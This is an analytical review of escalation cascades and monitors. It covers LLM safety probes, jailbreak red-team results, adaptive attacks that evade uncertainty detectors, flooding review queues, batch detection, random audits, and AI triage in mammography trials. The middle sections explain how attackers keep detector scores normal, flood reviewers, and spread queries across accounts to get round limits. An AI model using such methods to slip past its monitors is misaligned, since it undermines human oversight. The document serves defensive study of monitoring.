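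Pona and colleagues compared the methods on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, with Gemma-3-27B as the expert. At a 35% budget, CTD beat the median rule by 4.0 points in AUROC and 2.8 points in accuracy. The gains were almost the same (3.8 and 2.8 points) when they used the predicted value to choose a fixed share of each batch. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the better signal rather than the calibration procedure.

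The predictor was far from accurate, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 between predicted and true values. It still improved the choice of which inputs to escalate, partly by learning which kinds of text the expert handles better. The table shows how the two methods distributed their escalations at a 20% budget.

| Type of text | Average value over all inputs | Share escalated by CTD | Share escalated by median rule |
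|---|---|---|---|
| Online harm | 0.238 | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| Clinical notes | 0.102 | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Doctor–patient dialogue | 0.140 | 31.5% | 11.3% |
| Tool use | 0.093 | 7.5% | 35.3% |

The median rule used most of its budget on records of tool use, where the expert added the least. CTD escalated many more of the conversations about online harm, though the median rule's escalations in that dataset were slightly more valuable on average (0.485, compared with 0.470 for CTD).

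CTD had an advantage in this comparison because its value predictor learned from labelled examples from the same four datasets that Pona and colleagues used for testing, while the safety probe learned only from synthetic conversations. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 labelled examples from a new setting noticeably improved their probe, and that with more examples it could outperform a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. A designer with 1,380 labelled examples might therefore do as well as CTD by retraining the safety probe on them and continuing to escalate when the probe is uncertain.

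CTD can also guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of a maximum budget. In one test, Pona and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 80% and allowed a 10% chance of failure. Over 500 random splits of the data, CTD returned a threshold that missed the target in 5.6% of them. A simpler method, which accepted any threshold with a measured accuracy of at least 80%, missed it in 43.6%. However, CTD found no acceptable threshold in 34% of splits, and in the others it escalated an average of 45.2% of inputs, compared with 20.8% for the simpler method.

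### When the expert is weak

Pona and colleagues repeated the experiment using Llama-3.2-1B, the same small model whose activations the probe used, as an expert that was worse than the probe. The average value of escalation was negative on all four datasets.

If a cascade must use its full budget and always accepts the expert's score, a larger budget eventually makes it worse. At a 100% budget, it performs the same as the expert alone. Good routing can't prevent this decline. It occurred even when Pona and colleagues chose inputs by their true value, which no real system knows.

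CTD avoided the problem by leaving part of its budget unused. During calibration, it discards any threshold that increases escalation without improving results on held-out data. With the weak expert, it escalated only about 35% of inputs, even when the budget allowed 80%. At a 35% budget, it beat the median rule by 4.4 points in AUROC and 6.6 points in accuracy.

A weak expert can still be useful on some inputs. At a 20% budget, the clinical notes that CTD escalated had an average value of 0.057, compared with −0.182 for all clinical notes. The notes chosen by the median rule averaged −0.230, so the expert did worse on them than it would have on a random selection. Averaging the probe's and expert's scores, as McKenzie and colleagues do, prevented most of the loss in performance. But the system still ran the expert on every escalated note and did little better than the probe alone.

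A much larger language model can also be worse than a probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. They split records of agents' work into segments, such as a single request or action, and labelled each one harmful or safe. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless examples, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments. A monitor that examined the text with the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

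This probe is more complex than a linear one. It has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation with every token, so a score can depend on earlier messages. It was trained on over a million labelled segments. Language models labelled both the training and test data by working through a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. The probe could therefore learn how these models apply the policy, which may explain part of its lead over Kimi K3.

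Even so, the result shows that a designer can't assume the more expensive model is the better judge. If a probe like this escalated its uncertain cases to Kimi K3 and always accepted the answer, the combined system could be less accurate than the probe alone. The overall figures don't show which of the two is better on the cases the probe would escalate, so a designer needs to compare them on those cases.

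### Red-team results

The most informal tests were about 100 prompts that McKenzie and colleagues wrote by hand. The probe gave a high-stakes score to a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the score fell when they removed the word "emergency". It scored some high-stakes prompts too low. These examples show that individual words can mislead the probe, but they don't provide a failure rate.

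Kramár and colleagues measured how many attacks each of their monitors missed. The table includes the probe from their cascade and two language models that could serve as the expert. The last row covers harmful prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to make them harder to detect.

| Attacks | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
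| Attacks over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The probe was the best of the three on known jailbreaks and the worst on the other two sets. Even if Flash checked every rewritten prompt, it would miss about one in five. In the cascade, Flash checks only those in the middle band, so it can't correct the probe when the probe confidently passes an attack. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this research in Gemini, where they can stop less determined users.

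Alfano and colleagues report a much larger effect. They replayed attacks that red-teamers had adapted to Beam, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% without the probe to 0.56% with it. But in a replay, attackers can't change their approach when the probe catches them. They also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, by which time a user watching the text appear might already have seen some of the harmful content.

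In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, people could keep trying to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and Anthropic offered rewards for finding one. The company counted a strategy as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it worked on more than five of the questions. For a strategy to work on a question, the answer had to meet at least half as many grading criteria as one from a model without safeguards.

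| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final system had the lowest rate, with one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries and about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. One vulnerability is very little data, though. Assuming that discoveries are independent, a system as vulnerable as the first cascade would show at most one vulnerability in that many queries about 48% of the time, and a system as vulnerable as the previous generation would do so about 12% of the time. The rates are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed the rewards and the questions before testing the first cascade.

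The results suggest that making the monitor about 40 times cheaper didn't make it much easier to defeat. That may be the more important finding for a company deciding whether to replace an expensive classifier with a cascade.

The participants found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against the first cascade either. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find such strategies, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid participants had therefore sent 569,000 queries without finding a weakness that more skilled attackers could find. The footnote is not about the final system, which received about a third as many queries.

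## Tests with attackers who adapt to the detector

Researchers usually test a detector on attacks that predate it and were designed only to make the model err. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows the detector or can probe it, also tries to keep the detector's score in the normal range.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 95% of the known inputs that fool a classifier also make it uncertain, and that an escalation rule catches only those. A test on the known inputs would give a detection rate of 95%. But an attacker who adapts to the rule only needs inputs like the other 5%, and the test doesn't measure how hard those are to find on purpose.

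Many of these detectors rest on the assumption that a hostile image lies some distance from natural images, so the network should be more uncertain about it than about a clean one. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) stated this in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*. The assumption may hold for images made only to cause an error, but it may fail when the attacker also tries to keep uncertainty low.

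### When attackers also aim for low uncertainty

In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of attacker on their own detector. LiBRe replaces the last part of a trained image network with 20 slightly different versions and measures how much their internal features differ for the same image. The researchers also trained the versions to differ on images with a little random noise added, hoping to make them sensitive to small changes of every kind.

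On ImageNet, LiBRe's AUROC was at least 0.983 against each of ten ordinary attacks, and the network was as accurate as before. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues repeated the attacks, this time also optimizing them for low uncertainty. The AUROC fell to between 0.04 and 0.25 for seven of the ten. It stayed above 0.96 for the other three, but two of those were single-step attacks, which are generally the weakest kind.

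An AUROC of 0.04 is far worse than guessing and means that a random normal image looked more uncertain than a random hostile one 96% of the time. A system that escalated the most uncertain images would check hostile ones less often than random selection would. Escalating the least uncertain images instead wouldn't help for long, because it would let ordinary attacks through and the attacker could adapt again.

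Some ordinary attacks lowered uncertainty even though they weren't designed to. Deng and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities varied, instead of the internal features. They applied this measure to MC dropout, an older method that compares a network's outputs when random parts of it are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.013 on one ordinary attack and 0.049 on another. Whether hostile images raise uncertainty therefore depends on the measure used.

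Gursoy and Mansard ran a similar test on TriScore, their 2026 detector that combines energy with two other signals. Their attacker had full access to the network, the detector and its calibration settings, and could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack succeeded only if the network mislabelled the image and the detector failed to flag it at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. The table gives the success rates on 2,000 images per network.

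| Network | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker adapts to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looked safest against the ordinary attack but was the most vulnerable to the adaptive one. A test on ordinary attacks may therefore not even show which of two systems is safer.

The adaptive attacker made the networks mislabel nearly every image, so the detector was the only defence left. Among images that the network had originally labelled correctly, the detector caught 15% of the attacks on ViT-B/16 but only 0.6% to 4% on the other three networks. Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught more attacks on those three.

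The attacker's two aims, fooling the model and evading the detector, compete. When Gursoy and Mansard gave evasion too much weight, the attack succeeded on only 15% to 31% of images. On RegNet, this was well below the 44.7% success rate of an attacker who ignored the detector. A tester who tried only those settings would have concluded that adapting to the detector makes an attacker weaker. A detector may therefore survive an adaptive test because the testers didn't search hard enough for a strong attack.

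### Hostile prompts to language models

The attackers in these image tests could work out how every small change would affect the score. People who attack a commercial chatbot usually have much less access, but they aren't limited to small changes. The success rates for images therefore can't serve as estimates for text.

Still, language models have shown similar weaknesses. Google's probe missed prompts that another model had rewritten to avoid detection much more often than it missed known jailbreaks. That probe scored harm, but Hu and Su's made-up conversations affected confidence. Those conversations all followed one simple pattern, so an attacker who tuned them to a particular model might affect its confidence more.

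### Flooding the reviewers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, found that an attacker can ruin a network's uncertainty estimates without changing its accuracy. A company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attacker can make errors look certain so that they escape review, or make correct decisions look uncertain so that they use up reviewers' time.

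An attacker may want only the second effect. In the earlier hypothetical service, reviewers read 20,000 escalated messages a day and find 600 harmful ones. Suppose an attacker adds 2% to a day's traffic by sending 20,000 harmless messages that produce high uncertainty in the cheap model. The queue doubles to 40,000. If reviewers still read 20,000 messages, picked at random, they now find about 300 harmful ones.

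A fixed review budget can make this worse. If the service escalates only the top-ranked 2% of messages and the attacker's messages all rank above the harmful ones, reviewers may find almost nothing harmful. Asking reviewers to work faster instead risks the fatigue effect modelled in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

Using a model instead of people to review escalated exchanges limits the damage from a flood of them. In Anthropic's cascade, an escalated exchange uses about 18 times as much computation as the average one, so a flood would be expensive. But the bill can't exceed the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic, which a company may be able to afford for a few days. Few companies could hire enough people at short notice to read all their traffic.

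Däubener and colleagues' certificate against needless escalations is of little help here because it covers only small changes to an image, not a new message written to be confusing.

A simple precaution is to limit how much of the queue any one account can fill. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. The limit would also delay reviews for honest customers whose work regularly confuses the model, such as a security firm that analyses attack code.

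### Operators who fake uncertainty

The company that runs a model can also manipulate the model's uncertainty. Rabanser considers an institution that uses abstention as a pretext. For example, a lender that doesn't want to serve a certain group of applicants but can't openly reject them could alter its model to report low confidence for that group while leaving the predictions unchanged. Their applications would then go to a slow manual review or not be processed at all, and the lender could describe this as caution.

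Checking the model's accuracy or reading the written escalation policy would not reveal this. The proposed audit looks for a side effect of artificial doubt, which makes a model *underconfident*, or right more often than its confidence implies. An auditor runs the model on labelled reference cases and compares its confidence with its accuracy. If the model reports 60% confidence on 200 applications from the group, it should be right on about 120 of them if it is calibrated. If it is right on 190, its accuracy is 95% and the low confidence needs an explanation.

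A dishonest lender could respond by showing the auditor a different model, one whose scores it hasn't manipulated. Rabanser's audit therefore includes a cryptographic proof that the reported scores came from the deployed model. The proof doesn't reveal the model's parameters, which the lender may have legitimate reasons to keep private.

The audit depends on having reference cases from the affected group. If the group makes up 1% of a reference set of 1,000, the auditor has only ten cases from it, and a gap of 35 percentage points within the group changes the overall average by 0.35 points. The auditor therefore needs some idea of which groups to check. Even a clear gap doesn't prove intent, because an honestly trained model can be underconfident about a group that was rare in its training data. An auditor can require the lender to fix the gap whether or not it was intentional.

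### Training for doubt and combining signals

One defense against adaptive attackers is to train a model to be uncertain about anything slightly different from a normal input. This works well against attackers who ignore the detector. When Deng and colleagues added their noise training to two other detectors, the AUROC on one ordinary attack rose from 0.029 to 0.990 for one and from 0.102 to 0.986 for the other.

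But LiBRe had already been trained this way when its AUROC fell to 0.04. Random noise covers few of the changes an attacker might choose. Deng and colleagues suggest training on adaptive attacks, but they left this to future work. Tramèr's proof gives a reason to expect only moderate gains, because a detector that withstood such attacks would be nearly as hard to build as a classifier that did.

Another response is to combine signals that fail in different ways, so that an attacker has to keep all of them normal at once. TriScore combines three such signals, and they complemented each other against ordinary attacks. But all three come from the same network, and an attacker with full access could lower the combined score directly. Images that Gursoy and Mansard designed to evade only TriScore also evaded five older detectors at least 99% of the time.

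Attackers may find it harder to evade several signals at once when the signals come from separate models. Anthropic's final cascade combines a probe with a separate classifier, but its red-team results don't isolate the effect of combining the two scores.

### Judging queries in batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports more promising results with a detector that combines two signals and evidence from multiple inputs. The detector compares a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean images. It measures how widely the network's internal features are spread across the batch, and how much each image's features move when random noise is added to the image.

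To set the threshold, the method shuffles the reference images and queries together, divides them into two new groups and measures the difference again. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This limits false alarms to 5% because normal queries are exchangeable with the reference images, the same property that conformal prediction relies on.

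In the main adaptive test, the attacker tried both to fool the classifier and to minimise whichever signal the detector used. The table shows how often the detector flagged a batch of adversarial images made from CIFAR-10.

| Signal | Ordinary attack, 10 queries | Adaptive attack, 10 queries | Adaptive attack, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Sensitivity to noise | 49% | 39% | 91% |
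| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The signal that detected the ordinary attack perfectly was the easier one to suppress. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker finds it harder to reduce sensitivity to noise while still fooling the classifier. Combining the signals helped a great deal against the adaptive attack. Larger batches did too, since many small deviations are easier to notice together than one at a time.

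A second adaptive attack was much more successful, although the first test had suggested nearly perfect detection. Even with 50 queries per batch, the combined detector raised an alarm only 44.8% of the time, slightly more than the 41.5% for a detector using only sensitivity to noise. Checking batches still had an advantage, because a recent detector that judges each image separately caught none of the same attacker's images.

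All these batches contained only hostile images, which is the easiest case. Zhou and colleagues also used an ordinary attack to test batches that mixed hostile and clean images. When a fifth of a 50-image batch was hostile, the combined detector raised an alarm 35% of the time, compared with 78% for a detector that used only the spread of features. Adding a weak signal to a strong one can therefore make detection worse.

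Attacks are even harder to detect when they make up a smaller share of queries. With a stronger version of the ordinary attack and batches of 1,000 queries, the combined detector flagged 96% of batches when 10% of the queries were hostile and 40% when 5% were. When 1% were hostile, it flagged 6.7% of batches, barely above the 5% it is allowed to flag when every query is clean.

Zhou and colleagues show that halving the hostile share requires about four times as much data for the same chance of detection, and that the reference set has to grow along with the batch. Their test with 10% hostile queries used 100 reference images. By this rule, the hypothetical service, where 0.1% of messages are harmful, would need roughly 1.8 million reference messages and a batch of the same size. Each batch would take nearly two days of traffic and produce at most one alarm, which wouldn't by itself identify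 the harmful messages.

Grouping queries by account would help, because hostile messages are likely to make up a much larger share of a malicious user's traffic than of traffic overall. Zhou and colleagues propose slowing down a suspicious source or sending its traffic to a person. The attacker can respond by spreading hostile messages across accounts or mixing them with ordinary messages, but both take effort.

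Ordinary changes in traffic can also cause false alarms. On a newly collected set of clean images in the same ten categories, the two signals raised alarms on 8% and 10% of batches instead of the intended 5%. Zhou and colleagues then raised the thresholds until only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, and each signal still caught over 99% of batches from the ordinary attack. They did not repeat this test with an adaptive attacker, whose images would lie much closer to the threshold.

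### Secrecy and limits on queries

Deng and colleagues concluded that attackers who knew exactly how LiBRe worked could probably defeat it, but that it would remain powerful against attackers who didn't. Their evidence supports only part of this conclusion. LiBRe's AUROC was at least 0.98 on adversarial images made for a different network, but those images weren't designed to evade an uncertainty detector. An attacker who suspected that a detector was in use could practise on a similar one first.

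A company can make it harder for attackers to practise against its detector by limiting how many queries each account may send and suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms. In Anthropic's red-team programme, participants needed 198,000 queries to find one serious weakness in the final cascade. As a rough estimate, the same search would take about 200 accounts if each were limited to 1,000 queries.

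That is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, but less so for an organised one. Limits also help only while attackers are still searching for a method. Once they find one that works, they can use it with a few queries or share it. Attackers who can practise on openly available models may also need few queries to the protected one, though how well their methods transfer varies between systems.

### Random audits of confident cases

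All the defences so far depend on a score that an attacker can try to influence. If a service instead checks a random sample of the inputs it would otherwise accept, the attacker can't lower an input's chance of being sampled by making it look normal.

If reviewers check each accepted input with probability r, the chance that they see at least one of n hostile inputs is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For a single hostile input, it is only 1%.

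| Hostile inputs | Chance of seeing at least one, 1% audit | Chance of seeing at least one, 5% audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Random audits therefore help against repeated misuse, but not against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. To have a 95% chance of catching a single hostile input, reviewers would have to check 95% of all inputs. In the earlier warehouse example, an audit would probably miss the first theft, though it might expose a long series of thefts.

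Finding one hostile input also doesn't stop the others. The hypothetical service accepts 980,000 messages a day, including 400 harmful ones. Auditing 1% of the accepted messages would use 9,800 of the 20,000 reviews available and find about four of the 400. If the reviewers skipped half of their escalated messages to make time for the audit, they would miss about 300 harmful ones.

A smaller audit makes more sense in that case. Checking 0.1% of accepted messages takes about 5% of the reviewers' time and has a 33% chance of finding at least one missed harmful message on any given day, or 94% over a week. The reviewers can then search past traffic for similar messages and add them to the cheap model's training data. The audit should be larger when more of the harmful messages come from people who have learned to pass the detector, because the service then loses less by moving reviewers from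 escalated messages to random ones.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every hostile input they read. An input written to look ordinary to a model may also look ordinary to a person. If reviewers recognise only 70% of those they check, the chance that a 1% audit exposes at least one of 100 hostile inputs falls from 63% to 50%.

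## Trials in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening programmes learn about many of their misses, because a tumour that radiologists overlook often causes symptoms later, whereas a service that monitors chatbot traffic rarely learns which harmful messages it missed. The programmes also screen very large numbers of women, and researchers can measure how accurate the radiologists are. But screening has no attackers, so success there doesn't show that escalation would work against them.

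In the Dutch programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to *recall* her for further tests. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that the programme screened 874,391 women in 2024, recalled 20,002 and found 6,303 cancers, or about 7 per 1,000 women screened. Each year, doctors diagnose about 2,200 more cancers within two years of a negative result. These *interval cancers* make up about a quarter of the combined total.

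By the estimates Gommers cites, radiologists could have caught between 14% and 35% of interval cancers on the earlier images. Some of the others grew quickly after the screening. A randomised trial can still use interval cancers to compare two ways of reading the images, since fast-growing tumours should be equally common in both groups. The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure of success, because some of those would never have caused harm.

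Researchers have tested three ways of using AI in breast cancer screening. A Dutch study simulated letting the AI decide alone when it was confident. In Germany, radiologists still read every examination but could see which ones the AI had confidently classed as normal. A Swedish trial used the AI's risk estimate to determine whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

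RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested the first design on 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer in each examination and separately measured its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers set thresholds for both measures on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

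The AI looks for suspicious regions and estimates how likely each is to be malignant. The best of eight uncertainty measures applied the entropy formula from semantic entropy to the average probability that the most suspicious region was malignant.

With two outcomes and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. Escalating cases with entropy above a threshold therefore means escalating those with p in a middle band, much as Google's cascade does. More elaborate measures had no clear advantage. In *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), the network found about 97% of the malignant regions in the half it was most certain about, whether the researchers measured uncertainty by entropy or by how much the output varied when they skipped random layers.

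The table shows how the 2025 study's examinations divided.

| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| AUROC of the AI | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Escalation was useful because the AI was less reliable on the escalated examinations, even though they contained slightly fewer cancers per 1,000 than the examinations left to the AI.

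At the same rate of false alarms, the AI was less sensitive than double reading on the uncertain examinations. On the certain ones, it found 85.4% of cancers and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The value of escalation was therefore positive for the uncertain examinations and close to zero for the certain ones, as a good deferral rule requires. But the certain examinations included only about 77 cancers, too few to rule out a moderate disadvantage for the AI.

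The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the AI alone would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as double reading.

The system would have missed one cancer that screening had found. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had passed the images, the second had flagged them, and a further review led to the recall. The AI scored the case 30 out of 100, with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. Two other cancers scored 40 and 44, also too low for the AI to recall the women, but the system would have sent them to radiologists because their uncertainties were 0.86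 and 0.98.

Radiologists also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI, as Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Double reading found 72.3% of all cancers in the study, according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*. Together with the figures above, this implies that double reading found only about six in ten cancers among the uncertain examinations. Escalating these examinations was better than leaving them to the AI, but many cancers would still have been missed.

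The researchers also tested a simpler rule that ignored uncertainty. It dismissed examinations with low cancer scores and sent the rest to radiologists. To match double reading, it had to send them 91.1% of examinations, compared with 61.9% in the main design. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of measuring uncertainty, because the simpler rule never let the AI recall anyone. It therefore couldn't make up for cancers it missed, whereas the AI in the main design could do so by recalling women whom radiologists had passed.

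Letting the AI decide alone may be unpopular, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammograms. The AI would have made 19% of the recalls on its own. The researchers suggest letting it decide alone only when it is certain and the cancer score is low.

Because this was a simulation on old data from one screening unit, it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the AI's uncertain cases. Those cases may also take longer to read, so reading 38% fewer examinations might not save 38% of radiologists' time.

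### The analysis behind the German system

The German design began with another simulation, reported in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). The AI gives each examination one score between 0 and 1. Examinations that score below the lower threshold count as confidently normal, and those above the upper threshold count as confidently suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest without seeing the AI's output. The table shows results for three of the many threshold settings tested, at two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

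| Reader | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly passed | Healthy women passed by the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Combined, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Combined, more automatic dismissals | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Combined, fewer dismissals and more warnings | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI performed worse than a radiologist overall, but the two combined performed better than either alone. On the examinations where the AI was confident, it outperformed the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.982 on those examinations, compared with 0.951 on all examinations. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because excluding middle scores raises the AUROC of almost any detector. The comparison with radiologists on the same examinations is more convincing.

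However, the only cancers in the data were those that two radiologists had found by double reading. The 87.2% is therefore the share of those cancers that one radiologist found, and the simulation can't show how the AI or the radiologists would handle cancers that screening missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, including the wrong ones. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

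### PRAIM: confident tags in routine screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women that tested a version of this system in practice at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every examination. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see these tags in their worklist. It prepared a warning for about 1.5%, which the software showed only if a radiologist had first judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could then accept or reject the warning. For all other examinations, the software showed no AI opinion.

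An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists in this group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

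DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and some DCIS would never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Without data on interval cancers, the study can't show how much of the extra detection helped patients.

The warnings, which the researchers call a *safety net*, seem to explain much of the gain. The software shows them when it strongly suspects cancer, not when it is uncertain. It showed 2,233 in the AI group, and radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the women recalled this way, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, which is most of the estimated gain. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although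 the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the AI group among the examinations tagged as normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read any of the examinations tagged as normal, reading would have fallen by 56.7%. The recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than the control group's, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. This calculation counts a cancer as lost only if a radiologist had found it. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would become known only through later diagnoses.

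### How radiologists' choices biased PRAIM

Radiologists chose the software separately for each examination, when they could already see the AI's tag. Some read the normal examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one program didn't display well in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

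As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Across the study, radiologists found 14.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations without the tag and 0.17 with it. At these rates, the difference in tags alone would make the AI group's detection rate about 13% lower than the control group's. But the AI group's unadjusted rate was slightly higher, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0.

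Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis. They used each examination's tag and the pair of radiologists who read it to estimate the chance that it would fall in the AI group. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have fallen in either group. In a check where the AI should have had no effect, the method estimated a difference of only 0.8%.

The adjustment had large effects. It lowered the AI group's recall rate from 44.5 per 1,000 to slightly below the control group's 38.4. The adjustment is reasonable because it uses the tag that the radiologists saw, but it can't account for reasons that nobody recorded. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that the system can work in ordinary clinics, but weaker evidence of how much it improves detection.

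### How tags change the reading

In both simulations, the radiologists' decisions came from records made without AI. PRAIM allows a rough comparison of how radiologists read normal-tagged examinations with and without the AI software. They found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 of these examinations in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. The tag may have led them to overlook cancers, but the comparison rests on 20 and 25 cases, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which inattention alone would not explain.

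Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Normal examinations may be quicker to read anyway. Gommers controlled for this by having 12 radiologists read the same 150 examinations with and without AI support. When they could see the AI's risk rating, their average reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for low-risk examinations and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for medium-to-high-risk ones. An eye tracker showed that with AI support they looked at less of the breast but spent longer on the areas that contained tumours.

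This shift of attention raised the radiologists' average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers then ran a second experiment with nine radiologists and an unusually large number of AI errors.

| Examinations | AUROC without AI | AUROC with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accurate (102) | 0.899 | 0.970 |
| AI misleading (48) | 0.383 | 0.213 |

The radiologists did worse than guessing on the second group even without AI, because that group consisted of cancers that looked harmless and harmless tissue that looked like cancer. Seeing the AI's output made them do even worse. Hiding the AI's marks until the radiologist asked for them made no clear difference, but the AI's overall risk category was visible from the start in both versions.

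*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The size of the effect may differ in real clinics because the system was simulated and its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

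An expert who sees the first model's opinion is therefore not an independent check on it. PRAIM's software limits this problem for suspicious cases by showing its warning only after the radiologist has decided. Gommers suggests showing AI results only when the AI is certain. That would protect radiologists from the AI's uncertain results, but they could still be misled when it is certain and wrong.

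### MASAI: one reader or two

Of the three designs, only the Swedish trial, MASAI, was randomised. It assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

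| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase that large. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. With AI support, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower, and they found 29% more cancers at screening.

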